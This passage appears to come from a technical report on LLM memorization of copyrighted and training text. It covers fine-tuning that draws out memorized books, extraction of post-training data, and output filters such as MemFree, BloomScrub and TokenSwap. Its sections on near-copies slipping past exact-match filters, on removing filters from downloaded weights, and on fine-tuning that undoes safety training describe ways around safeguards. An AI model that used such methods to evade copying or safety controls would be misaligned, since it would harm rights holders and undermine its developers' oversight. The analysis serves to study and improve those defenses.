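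The three models also had similar scores on the same books, with correlations of at least 0.90. Famous books scored higher. The models would probably differ more if each company's post-training had removed text in its own way. The similarity points to pretraining data the companies have in common.

### What the coverage score measures

Liu and colleagues calculated the 48.5 percent score by generating 100 outputs for each excerpt and looking for runs of words that matched any part of the book. They discarded phrases that already appeared in the prompt, then counted every word that fell inside a remaining run from any of the outputs. The score does not mean that a user could read half the book, because the matches come from many attempts and a reader could put them in order only with the book in hand.

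Five words is also a very short run, and two writers can easily arrive at the same five words independently. The fifty-token test described earlier requires a much longer match. In the tests on books by other authors, 76.6 percent of the covered words lay in runs of five to nine words, and 5.6 percent lay in runs of 50 or more. Since coverage averaged 48.5 percent, about 2.7 percent of a book's words lay in runs of 50 or more, and about 11 percent lay in runs of ten or more. These figures come from GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek, and Llama's may differ.

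Liu and colleagues estimated how much of the score could arise by chance. The score averaged 0.9 percent between pairs of unrelated books, and 11.1 percent between a book and the fine-tuned models' outputs for an unrelated book. The second figure is higher than GPT-4o's score before fine-tuning, presumably because the fine-tuned models write more like novelists and use more of the same stock phrases. It is also close to the lowest scores of the instruction-tuned Llama, so for some books that model may have done no better than chance.

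Even 11.1 percent may be too low a baseline, because an output about the same characters in the same scene will share more short phrases with the book than an output about another story. A book too new for the models to have seen, prompted in the same way, would make a fairer comparison. Still, for some books the models reproduced hundreds of words in a row, which chance cannot explain. The following results are for GPT-4o after fine-tuning on another author's novels.

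| Book | Coverage | Longest run in one output | Runs of more than 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* (Neil Gaiman) | 91.9% | 394 words | 249 |
| *American Gods* (Neil Gaiman) | 49.4% | 181 words | 90 |
| *The Client* (John Grisham) | 47.2% | 20 words | 0 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* (Ali Hazelwood) | 43.0% | 17 words | 0 |

*American Gods* and *The Client* have nearly the same coverage score, but GPT-4o produced long passages of one and only fragments of the other. For *Coraline*, runs of 50 words or more covered 68.9 percent of the book. These long runs are the convincing evidence of memorization, so a court or a developer should look at them before the coverage score. They show heavy memorization of some books and slight memorization of many others.

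In GPT-4o, about 40 percent of the runs of more than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one the prompt described. A customer who fine-tunes a model to imitate a writer could receive that writer's actual sentences without asking for them, and a safeguard that checks only the request would have little basis for blocking them.

### Training a model to prefer a paraphrase

Ordinary post-training reduces copying as a side effect. *ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) trains models specifically to avoid it. The method, Paraphrase Preference Optimization, uses pairs of a memorized passage and its paraphrase to train the model to prefer the paraphrase.

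To build the pairs, Chen and colleagues took a million documents from a public collection of web pages, gave the model the first 64 tokens of each, and compared its next 32 tokens with the original. They kept the 16,000 passages that the model had reproduced most closely. A larger model then paraphrased each one. Writing x for the original passage and y for the paraphrase, the training reduces the DPO loss

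−log σ( β log[p(y) / p₀(y)] − β log[p(x) / p₀(x)] ).

Here p is the probability the model in training gives to a text, p₀ is the probability the starting model gave to it, and β is a constant that sets the scale. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training, p equals p₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the paraphrase gains probability relative to the original.

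The loss rewards a relative change and does not require the original to disappear. Suppose training makes a 50-token passage 100 times less likely, from 0.61 to 0.006. If the reduction is spread evenly, each token still has a probability of about 0.90, so a system that always picks the most probable token will still reproduce the whole passage. If the reduction falls on one token, the reproduction stops there, but the text on either side is as easy to produce as before.

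Chen and colleagues' results suggest that models trained with ParaPO tend to stop reproducing a memorized passage partway through. In stories by Tulu 3 8B, a chat model built on Llama 3.1 8B, ParaPO reduced the share of eleven-token sequences that also occur in the Pile from 7.5 to 3.8 percent, but reduced the share of five-token sequences only from 97.4 to 97.0 percent.

ParaPO has a clear advantage over a list of forbidden titles because it also reduces copying of passages outside its training pairs. Those pairs came from web pages, yet the model reproduced fewer book passages as well as fewer of the other web passages it had memorized. On the Llama 3.1 8B base model, the share of test passages from books that it substantially reproduced fell from 15.6 to 1.6 percent. An unlearning method aimed at the same book collection brought that figure to zero but barely reduced copying in creative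 writing. The choice of training passages matters, since the figure for books fell only to 12.6 percent when Chen and colleagues built the pairs from random passages instead of memorized ones.

ParaPO also removed nearly all of the base model's ability to quote text that people want quoted. Chen and colleagues asked for the openings of public-domain books and poems by title. The model got 26.5 percent of them substantially right before ParaPO and 1.5 percent after it. Its scores in general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning each fell by about three to five points. Another base model, Qwen 2.5 7B, lost less, but its quotation score still fell from 31.0 to 12.5 percent. The training pairs teach the model to avoid memorized wording, which includes well-known passages such as the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*.

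To restore the model's ability to quote, Chen and colleagues trained Tulu 3 with a standing instruction that either allowed or forbade copying, and reversed the preference in each pair when copying was allowed. They also mixed in ordinary preference data to protect the model's general abilities. The next table gives, for each version, the percentage of test passages it substantially reproduced, the percentage of eleven-token sequences in its creative writing that occur in the Pile, and the percentage of requested quotations it got substantially right.

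| Model | Web passages | Book passages | Creative writing | Wanted quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 33.4 | 16.0 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Tulu 3, ordinary post-training | 19.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| Tulu 3, told not to copy | 16.0 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| Tulu 3 with ParaPO | 15.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Tulu 3 with the switch, copying forbidden | 7.6 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| Tulu 3 with the switch, copying allowed | 16.1 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 27.5 |

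Ordinary post-training had already removed most of the copying from books without harming quotation, a good result for a method not designed for that purpose. But the test prompts the model with the opening of a passage, which suits a base model better than a chat model. The Llama 405B results also show how much text can come back after such a drop.

The switch recovered the wanted quotations only when copying was allowed. With copying forbidden, the model lost most of them, and its score on one instruction-following test fell from 32.8 to 23.9. It still could not tell a public-domain poem from a protected one. Product developers would have to decide when to turn the switch on, and users may ask a general-purpose chatbot for a famous speech and an original story in the same conversation.

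The switch also shows that forbidding copying did not erase the memorized text, because the same weights gave many more correct quotations under one instruction than under the other. Chen and colleagues likewise describe the model as keeping its verbatim memory and learning when not to use it. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, and larger models memorize more. A developer who adopts ParaPO would need to repeat the tests on a larger model, and again after a customer has fine-tuned it.

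### Post-training data can leak as well

Models can also memorize the text used in post-training. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied the data that developers use to teach a model to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems and behave safely. Companies often keep this data secret because it gives them a competitive advantage, so the researchers chose models whose developers had published it. They used OLMo 2, whose instruction-tuning stage used 939,000 examples, and another open model trained with reinforcement learning.

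Researchers generated text from OLMo 2 and searched the training examples for the closest match to each output. When they compared the texts character by character and required a similarity of at least 0.9, almost nothing counted as memorized. They then compared the texts using an embedding model, which represents each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. By their estimate, character matching had missed at least nine-tenths of the data that could be extracted.

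One output repeated a multiple-choice mathematics problem from the training data, with the same question and worked solution but different wrong answer choices. Most people would call this a copy, but it scored only 0.70 on character matching, compared with 0.986 on the embedding comparison. However, the embedding method also counts looser matches than the near-exact copies that this report calls memorization, and the researchers chose its cut-off of 0.95 by inspecting examples. Two routine algebra problems can also resemble each other because textbooks all use the same form.

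Barbero and colleagues then trained a base model on data they had extracted, and it recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance, so the extracted text was useful even where it was not exact. Real customer conversations or confidential documents used in post-training therefore need the same care as pretraining data. The technique depends on control over a model's input format that users of closed models do not normally have, so it does not directly show how much training data a commercial chatbot would leak.

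### Controlling who can fine-tune

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) points out that fine-tuning changes the model, so the result is no longer the one that the public uses. This also applies to the experiments of Liu and colleagues. The paper accepts that fine-tuning can bring out memorized text. It describes earlier experiments that extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles from a fine-tuned ChatGPT, and considers it very plausible that the same approach could reveal huge amounts of undiscovered memorization in leading models.

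How much the objection matters depends on the question. A fine-tuned model can show what the weights contain, provided that the fine-tuning data did not include the text, but anyone measuring how often an ordinary user receives a page of a novel should test the ordinary product. GPT-4o's low scores before fine-tuning suggest that its post-training worked well against the requests that Liu and colleagues tried. Other requests might still draw out training data, as the unusual prompt did with ChatGPT in 2023.

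A company that runs its model on its own servers can also decide who may fine-tune it. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, though apparently not because of copying. It told customers about the change on 7 May 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. Active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to an email quoted in the forum post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. The poster guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying models.

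Closing the service removes this route at one company, but also takes a useful product away from customers who never wanted to copy anything. A company could instead screen the data that customers upload. This would catch some deliberate misuse, but a screen for protected or harmful material would let through public-domain novels, which brought back memorized text about as well as copyrighted ones did.

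A company could also limit what fine-tuning can change. Qi and colleagues tested a training objective that keeps a model's predictions for the first five tokens of each reply close to those of the original model. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent under the standard objective. It learned to summarize conversations almost as well as under the standard objective, but scored about four points lower in mathematics. A company could apply this objective to every customer's fine-tuning. It is uncertain whether this would reduce copying, because a model can begin a story with original text and reproduce a memorized passage later.

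The most direct check is to test each fine-tuned model for copying before the customer can use it. The company would have to choose which works to test, but it could start with famous books, which the models had memorized most. None of this helps once the weights are public, as with Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune without asking Meta.

Companies that host a model can also keep checking its output after a customer has fine-tuned it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty response because Google's recitation filter had flagged the text, which lowered some of the model's scores. The filter blocked some outputs from Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*, but the fine-tuned model still covered 85.1 percent of the book, and one passage that got through was 445 words long.

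## Output filters and rules applied during generation

An output filter checks a model's output for the wording of memorized passages, whatever the prompt. It can check the finished answer or intervene while the model is choosing tokens. Liu and colleagues list output filters among AI companies' usual safeguards.

### Matching sequences of tokens

An exact-match filter needs an index of the text it protects. To build it, the developer cuts each protected document into overlapping sequences of a fixed length: tokens 1 to 10, tokens 2 to 11, and so on. The filter cuts the model's output in the same way and looks up each sequence in the index.

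When the filter finds a match, it can discard the answer and have the model generate another. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, call this retroactive censoring. It works badly when the model assigns a very high probability to a memorized passage, because each new attempt produces the same text and the user gets no answer.

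MemFree decoding checks each proposed token against an index of sequences from the training data before adding it to the text. Suppose the index holds five-word sequences, including "once upon a midnight dreary", and the model has written "once upon a midnight". If the model proposes "dreary", the filter finds the completed sequence in the index and sets the probability of "dreary" to zero. The model then samples from the remaining words. The filter only has to look up the sequence that ends in the proposed token, because all the earlier ones have already passed.

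The sequence length is a compromise, since short sequences include many everyday phrases that nobody owns and long ones let short copies through. Ippolito and colleagues chose ten tokens, which they consider cautious. At that length, the filter can block "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog."

### Fitting the index into memory

MemFree stores sequences from the training data in a Bloom filter, because a plain copy of the text could run to terabytes and would be too slow to search for every token. A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a sequence, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a seemingly random position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a sequence, the program calculates its positions and reads the bits there. If any bit is 0, the sequence is certainly not in the index, so the filter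 never misses a stored sequence. If all the bits are 1, the sequence is probably in the index, but other sequences may have set the same bits, which produces a false positive.

For N sequences and a false-alarm rate f, the number of bits needed is

m = −N ln f / (ln 2)².

At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the filter needs seven hash functions and about 9.6 bits per sequence, regardless of the sequence's length. Ten tokens of ordinary English stored as plain text would take about 320 bits. Reducing the false-alarm rate by a factor of ten requires another 4.8 bits per sequence.

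Ippolito and colleagues built a filter for the Pile, GPT-Neo's 825-gigabyte training collection. The filter took up 1.6 gigabytes because they left out sequences that seldom occur in the data, which a model is less likely to memorize. By their figures, a filter with every sequence would have needed 40.5 gigabytes. Lookups were fast enough, since one processor core made 10,000 in about 50 milliseconds and a typical 50-token continuation needed only a few dozen.

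A false-alarm rate of 1 percent sounds low, but it applies to every lookup. If the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a 500-token answer is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.99.

False alarms do little harm in MemFree because each one rules out only one word. A filter that withholds the whole answer after a single match would need a lower false-alarm rate. To keep the chance of wrongly withholding a 500-token answer to 1 percent, the rate would have to be about 1 in 50,000, which takes about 22.5 bits per sequence. Requiring a long run of consecutive matches would also make wrongly withheld answers less likely.

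### Filters in commercial products

By 2022, GitHub's Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, had a filter that withheld some suggestions. GitHub's description at the time, which Ippolito and colleagues reprint, says that users could turn the filter on or off. When it was on, Copilot compared each suggestion and the code around it with public code on GitHub, and withheld the suggestion if about 150 characters matched, ignoring differences in spacing.

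Google's recitation filter has a similar effect, and it left Gemini's responses empty in some of Liu and colleagues' tests. They cite a thread on Google's developer forum about requests that return no response, with "recitation" given as the reason. A programmer loses little when a code suggestion is missing, because the next keystroke brings another, but someone who has asked for a long report loses all of it if one paragraph triggers the filter.

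### Near-copies that pass

MemFree prevented almost all exact copying. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model completed more than 12,000 of the 30,000 test passages word for word without MemFree, but only four with it. Those four were too rare to be in the index.

Many of the new outputs were still recognizably the same text, with a different spelling, punctuation mark or spacing, or with "&" in place of "and". After the filter forces a different token, almost everything before that token still comes from the memorized passage, so the most probable next tokens lead back to it. Changing one token in every ten is enough to satisfy the filter, and a reader would hardly notice. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, MemFree's outputs still averaged about 0.6 against the originals, and Ippolito and colleagues counted anything above 0.75 as a near-copy. The sample had many heavily repeated passages,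 so the average is higher than it would be for typical training text.

Copilot's filter had the same weakness. Ippolito and colleagues found that it let through well-known public code with small differences in naming or layout. Some of these near-copies appeared when the researchers gave Copilot the beginning of a common file, without trying to get around the filter. They shared the paper with researchers at GitHub and OpenAI before submitting it.

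The work dates from 2022, and Copilot's filter may have changed a good deal since then, but the finding about exact matching doesn't depend on the product. A filter catches an altered copy only if its designers told it to ignore that kind of alteration, and a more capable model can alter text in more ways. Ippolito and colleagues expected a cat-and-mouse game over what counts as a copy. An output filter spares developers the search for prompts that elicit copied text, but they still have to search for alterations that let a copy get past the filter.

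### Rewriting the answer

A later method, BloomScrub, replaces whole sentences instead of single tokens (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*). After the model finishes a draft, BloomScrub searches it for quotations using an index of 25-character sequences. It joins overlapping matches, so 26 matches in a row make a quotation of 50 characters. It ignores capitals, punctuation and spacing, which deals with several of the disguises found in 2022. If the longest quotation exceeds a chosen limit, a second model rewrites the draft, using a list of the offending quotations. BloomScrub checks the new version and repeats the process if necessary. If a long quotation remains after the last permitted round, it can decline to answer.

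With that last step, the method guarantees that no answer contains an indexed quotation longer than the limit, because a Bloom filter never misses a stored sequence. The guarantee covers only the indexed text and only its exact wording, apart from differences that the program ignores.

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 28,000 *New York Times* articles, and separately on 10,000 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, so that it would memorize them. They then gave it the first 200 tokens of each article to continue. The table shows the longest match between any of the model's continuations and the original article, and a score from 0 to 100 for factual questions about the articles.

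| Method | Longest match, *New York Times* | Longest match, CNN and *Daily Mail* | Facts, *New York Times* | Facts, CNN and *Daily Mail* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 542 characters | 314 characters | 47.9 | 27.7 |
| Standing instruction to the model | 542 characters | 575 characters | 44.2 | 27.4 |
| MemFree | 73 characters | 164 characters | 45.0 | 25.8 |
| BloomScrub, without declining | 54 characters | 50 characters | 47.8 | 27.7 |

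The standing instruction, a set of rules the developer places before every conversation, did not reduce copying in the worst case. BloomScrub reduced copying the most and kept almost all of the model's factual knowledge. It cut the share of answers containing a quotation of more than 100 characters from about 20 percent, the rate without any control, to 0.1 percent or less.

Neither method was clearly better at preserving the quality of the writing. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on how much of the original article's information they kept. On the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, the score fell from 2.8 to 2.5 with BloomScrub, but only to 2.7 with MemFree. However, MemFree sometimes damaged the grammar, because it can block a word that the sentence needs and accept whatever the model produces instead.

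At a limit of 50 characters, or about ten words, 10.9 percent of the *New York Times* answers still contained a longer quotation after rewriting, so guaranteeing the limit would mean refusing roughly one answer in nine. Some of those quotations are long names, such as "The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which has 62 characters and which no rewriting model can paraphrase. A limit of 100 characters would avoid nearly all of these refusals.

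BloomScrub is also slower than a lookup. Each round generates the whole answer again, so two rounds take about three times as much generation as using no filter, if the rewriting model is as large as the first. Stricter limits require more rounds. A chatbot that shows its answer word by word would have to hold the text back until the check is complete.

### Borrowing the small words

All of these filters need an index. TokenSwap does without one. Prashant, Ponkshe and Salimi (2025), in *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLMs*, start from the fact that small models memorize very little but know how to use words such as "the", "in" and "which". Their method runs a small model beside the large one and lets it decide between 110 common grammatical words. For each possible next token v, the combined probability is

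p(v) = α × p_small(v) if v is one of the 110 words,

p(v) = p_large(v) otherwise.

The factor α scales the small model's probabilities for the 110 grammatical words so that they sum to the total the large model gave those words. The large model thus still sets the probability that the next word is a grammatical one, while the small model determines how that probability is divided among the 110 words.

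Suppose a memorized passage continues with "the", and the large model gives that word nearly all the probability. The small model, which has not memorized the passage, might give "the" only 40 percent of the probability it assigns to the 110 words as a group. The combined model then writes "the" about 40 percent of the time. The 110 words make up about 23 percent of ordinary text, so a 50-token passage contains about twelve of them. If each has a 40 percent chance of matching the original, the chance that all twelve match is 0.4^12, or about 1 in 60,000. Prashant and colleagues prove that the chance of an exact copy shrinks exponentially with the length of the passage if each of these words disrupts the copy independently.

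In a test on 184 passages that Pythia 6.9B had memorized, TokenSwap cut the share of exact copies from 65.2 to 6.0 percent. On 1,825 programming problems, it cut Llama 3 8B's share of exact or close copies from 9.65 to 0.96 percent. Because the second measure includes close copies, the drop shows that the method does more than change an occasional word. Once the grammar of a sentence has changed, the large model often can't return to the original wording.

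The small model, DistilGPT-2, has fewer than 100 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the large ones, so it should add little computing time. Six multiple-choice tests of reading and common sense showed almost no loss, but they don't measure how well a model writes. The combined model's ability to predict ordinary web text is a better guide. For Llama 3 8B, the prediction error rose from 2.38 to 2.52, so each correct token received about 13 percent less probability on average, a difference that users of a writing assistant might notice.

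TokenSwap has no list of protected texts, so it will disrupt the reproduction of a protected novel and the Gettysburg Address alike. It also doesn't stop a model from reproducing phone numbers or email addresses, because they contain no grammatical words. Prashant and colleagues left numbers out of the 110 words to protect the model's arithmetic, and they say that code may need a different set.

### A limit on the probability of copying

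Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, looked for a guarantee that would cover more than exact wording. They began with a principle of American copyright law. A copy infringes only if its maker had access to the original, so two poets who independently write the same poem are both in the clear. The natural comparison is therefore with a "safe" model that never saw the work in question. They call a model p *k-near access-free* if, for every protected work C, every prompt x and every output y,

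p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x).

With k = 0, the model is no more likely to produce any text than the safe model is. With k = 10, it may be about a thousand times more likely. The safe model has never seen the passage, so if the passage is long, the safe model gives it a minute probability such as 2^−100, and a thousandfold increase still leaves it very unlikely to appear. If the user pastes the passage into the prompt and asks for it back, the safe model will repeat it too, so the definition permits the model to do the same. Vyas and colleagues compare this with pasting text into a word processor.

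To build such a model, they split the training data into two halves so that each protected work appears in only one of them, and they train one model on each half. Call the models q₁ and q₂. For every possible output, the combined model takes the smaller of the two probabilities and rescales:

p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z, where Z = Σ min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)).

The sum runs over all possible outputs. Z measures how much the two models agree, from 0 if they never produce the same text to 1 if they are identical. Because the smaller of q₁ and q₂ is no larger than either, p is at most q₁/Z and at most q₂/Z. One of the two models never saw the work and serves as the safe model, so the guarantee holds with k = log₂(1/Z).

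Suppose that q₁ has memorized a passage and gives it a probability of 0.6, while q₂ was not trained on it and gives it 2^−100. The combined model takes the smaller probability and divides it by Z, which gives 2^−100/Z. Since q₁ has only 0.4 left for all other texts, Z can't be much more than 0.4. If the two distributions overlap enough on other texts for Z to reach 0.4, the passage has a probability of 2.5 × 2^−100. If they overlap so little that Z is 0.01, the probability is 100 × 2^−100. Both probabilities are too small for the passage to appear in practice.

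Summing the probabilities of all possible texts is infeasible, so the construction needs a shortcut, such as applying the rule to each token separately. Vyas and colleagues did this with two models of 350 million parameters and found that the combination predicted text slightly better than either model alone. The average allowance k per token was about 7 percent of the total uncertainty about the token. That is encouraging for typical text, but the average is a poor guide to memorized passages, where the two models disagree most.

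Their other shortcut draws a complete answer from an ordinary model trained on all the data. It accepts the answer only if the ordinary model's probability for it is at most 2^k times the probability under q₁ and under q₂, and otherwise draws again. If the test accepts half of all answers, the system needs two draws on average and the guarantee weakens by one bit. The system also has to run every answer it draws through all three models, so the developer has to train and operate three models instead of one.

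### When both halves contain the passage

The construction fails if the same passage gets into both halves of the data. If q₁ and q₂ both give the passage a probability of 0.6, the smaller value is also 0.6, and dividing it by Z, which is never more than 1, can't lower it. The combined model therefore reproduces the passage at least as often as either model alone. The inequality still holds, but it no longer limits copying of this passage because neither q₁ nor q₂ is safe for it.

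A developer could divide the data into more parts. If a work occurs in m documents, at least one of m + 1 parts won't contain it. This is practical for two or three copies, but a passage with 900 copies would require training 901 models, each on about a thousandth of the data. Alternatively, the developer could put everything that contains a work into the same part, but would then have to find every quotation, excerpt and pirated edition. Vyas and colleagues expect that sorting by content or author would be good enough for most works. But the passages that models memorize most are usually the ones with the most copies, and the method is least effective for those.

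According to Prashant and colleagues, CP-Fuse, a more recent method, also combines two models trained on separate data, but it continually adjusts how it weights their predictions so that the result stays equally far from both. The two models must have similar ability and the same vocabulary, and using both takes about twice the memory. Prashant and colleagues compared CP-Fuse with TokenSwap on models deliberately trained to memorize stories and summaries of mathematics papers, and on the passages from Pythia. The table shows the percentage of passages reproduced word for word.

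| Test | No control | CP-Fuse | TokenSwap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, separate training data | 83.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Stories, overlapping training data | 83.4 | 49.2 | 0.1 |
| Mathematics, separate training data | 93.6 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics, overlapping training data | 93.6 | 47.1 | 1.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B, already memorized passages | 65.2 | 29.4 | 6.0 |

When the combined models were trained on separate data, CP-Fuse did slightly better than TokenSwap. When their training data overlapped, it let through about half of the passages. These figures come from a paper proposing a rival method. CP-Fuse assumes separate data, but for the Pythia test the researchers paired two models from the same family because they could not find suitable models whose training data didn't overlap. The last row is therefore a poor test of the idea behind CP-Fuse, but it shows realistically what someone would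 get by combining existing models.

### Cohen's objection

Near access-freeness may not be enough to prevent copying, even with perfectly separated data. Cohen (2025) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a model can satisfy the definition and still reproduce its training data word for word.

One of his two proofs exploits the division by Z. Imagine a model that looks up the prompt in a table of plot descriptions and, if it finds a match, returns the corresponding book with certainty. Train q₁ this way on the half of the data that contains the book, and q₂ on the other half. Given the description, q₁ assigns the book a probability of 1 and everything else 0. If q₂ gives the book 2^−100, then the book is the only text to which both models give any probability at all. Z is therefore also 2^−100, and the combined model gives the book

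2^−100 / 2^−100 = 1.

The bound holds for this prompt with k = 100, which permits any output. Someone who knows what a book is about but none of its wording would receive the full text.

Cohen's other proof covers the case where a developer sets one small k for all prompts. The definition limits each answer separately, and each answer may still reveal up to k bits about the training data. Cohen constructs a model that stays within the limit on every answer but lets a user who asks enough questions piece together the entire dataset.

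Nobody would deliberately build either of these models, but the proofs show that the definition alone does not rule out copying. Cohen accepts that methods based on it may still give useful protection in many ordinary settings. He considers an experimental attack by other researchers good evidence that the draw-again method can fail in practice, though their version of the method differed from the original. He also presents a legal objection, which he attributes to Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, that a defendant who copied from the plaintiff can't escape liability by showing that he would otherwise have copied the same work from somewhere else.

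Cohen's replacement covers everything a user does with a model, including repeated questions, and the user's final text. It borrows the idea of a clean room, in which engineers who have never seen a rival's product build a compatible one from a description. If a user working with a model trained without a certain book or anything derived from it would copy a protected work with a probability of at most β, then the same user's probability of copying with the real model must be at most κ. The developer is responsible for keeping κ low, and the user for keeping β low. A user who types in a novel and asks the model to repeat it has a high β and gets no protection.

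Cohen shows that training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can change the model, meets this standard if no protected work appears in more than one training document. The resulting bound is roughly

κ ≈ e^ε × β × N,

where ε is the strength of the privacy limit (smaller is stricter) and N is the number of protected works behind the training data. With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, the multiplier is about 30 million. A user with a β of one in a billion gets a bound of about 3 percent, and a user with a β of one in a million gets no useful bound at all. Cohen guesses that a careful user's β lies somewhere between these two figures, and he describes the result as mainly of theoretical interest. It also brings back the problem of duplicates, since a developer would again have to find every document that borrows from each work.

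### Limits in practice

Exact-match filters are the easiest of these methods to add to an existing product, but they protect only text that is in the index. A developer can index its own training data, though it may not know who owns which parts. It can add a book to a Bloom filter in moments, but to remove one, for example after the publisher grants a licence, it generally has to rebuild the filter because different sequences share bits.

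A minimum match length lets short pieces of personal information through. Copilot's minimum of 150 characters and BloomScrub's of 50 are sensible for prose, because shorter matches are often coincidence, but a phone number has about a dozen characters and would pass both filters. A developer who wants to block phone numbers needs a separate filter that recognizes their format, and that filter will also block public numbers, such as a local library's.

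Filters can also block legitimate quotation, because they compare wording without considering why someone wants the text. Indexing a protected book also indexes the Bible verses and speeches it quotes, unless someone removes them. To measure how often the index would block correct answers, Ippolito and colleagues checked a collection of summaries of American bills and found that 88.6 percent of the reference summaries contained at least one blocked sequence. Some of the matches were false alarms, but others were the official names of laws, such as the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which a good summary has to include.

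Filters can work less well for speakers of languages other than English. GPT-Neo's vocabulary is based mainly on English and breaks foreign words into many small tokens, so ten tokens may amount to only a word or two. In one set of Russian texts, the index blocked 42.9 percent of all ten-token sequences, compared with 4.7 percent in the English version of the set. Ippolito and colleagues suggest using longer sequences or leaving out sources that a model may freely repeat, such as Wikipedia and legal documents. BloomScrub counts characters instead of tokens, which should reduce the difference between languages.

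Someone who has downloaded the model can leave out a filter such as MemFree or BloomScrub, or run TokenSwap's large model without the small one. The two-model construction can also be bypassed, because each model may have memorized its own share of the data, and whoever holds both can run them separately. Vyas and colleagues say that their method does not try to stop people from recovering training data from the model itself. It controls only the output of a system that its owner still operates.

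## How often deployed chatbots still reproduce protected text

Researchers test refusals and filters with passages and prompts they have picked. Finding out how often these safeguards fail in everyday use requires searching real conversations, which chatbot companies rarely share. A group of lawsuits has forced one company to share conversations.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles. A federal court in New York now handles that case together with others from news publishers and book authors, and OpenAI has had to give the news publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations. In early September 2026, both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. He had not ruled by 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

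The filings from September contain unusually detailed figures on copying in everyday use, but every figure comes from a party trying to win the case. The newest model they cover, GPT-4o mini, came out in 2024, so the figures don't show how products released in 2026 behave.

### Four layers of protection

OpenAI (2026) describes its safeguards in its motion against the book authors. As the defendant, OpenAI has a strong interest in showing that it tried hard to prevent copying.

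The first layer is deduplication. OpenAI says it has removed repeated passages from its training data since at least 2019, when it was working on GPT-2. For GPT-3 it began to catch near-verbatim copies as well as exact ones. For later models it also looked for long quotations that removing duplicate documents would miss because they recur in otherwise different documents, such as a paragraph of a novel quoted in many reviews.

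OpenAI also adjusts the training procedure. The algorithm goes through the whole training set before it repeats an excerpt. Two standard techniques make it harder for the model to rely on the peculiarities of one text. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay pulls the weights towards zero.

After pretraining, OpenAI trains its models to recognize and refuse requests for copyrighted text. It calls this training "enormously successful" based on internal evaluations, but gives no figure.

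The last layer is a Bloom filter that checks the output as the model generates it. Its index holds only part of the training data, because OpenAI fills it with sequences that its own tests showed the model was more likely to reproduce. A small index takes fewer resources to run and blocks fewer harmless phrases. But it won't include a passage that the tests didn't elicit, so the filter, much like a patch, depends on someone finding the passage first.

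OpenAI concedes that nothing in pretraining lets a model distinguish a common idiom or a public-domain speech from a popular passage in a copyrighted book, so refusals and the filter have to handle whatever the first two layers miss. OpenAI does not report how much each layer contributes, so other developers cannot tell from this account which layers to copy.

The news publishers' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026) draws on testimony from an OpenAI witness, Vincent Monaco, to describe an internal effort called Project Giraffe. The project began in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT's launch. Its staff built a filter, assembled 78 million ChatGPT conversations by June 2023, removed identifying details, and ran evaluations on the de-identified conversations. Much of the account is redacted, including most of the evaluation results. The court denied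 the publishers' request for evaluations that OpenAI had run since the lawsuits began, but left them free to ask again.

### Twenty-four cases in 20 million conversations

OpenAI's motion against the news publishers, *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), reports that the company's expert searched the 20 million conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim copies of passages. A similar search for 212 books found 14 verbatim or near-verbatim copies. The book authors' side searched a larger, overlapping set.

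| Who searched | Conversations | Works | Cases found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | 20 million | Articles from five news plaintiffs | 24 | 0.00012% |
| OpenAI's expert | 20 million | 212 books | 14 | 0.00007% |
| The book authors' side | 108 million | The authors' books | 31 | 0.00003% |

According to OpenAI, the news publishers' own experts also found very low rates. The highest was 0.00011 percent, for the Times and the Daily News group together. The rate was 0.00002 percent for the magazine and website publisher Ziff Davis, 0.000002 percent for The Intercept, and 0.000008 percent for the Center for Investigative Reporting. OpenAI presents each rate as minute, but they cover different publishers' works, so the overall rate is their sum. If the experts used comparable samples and methods, that is about 0.00014 percent, close to OpenAI's own figure.

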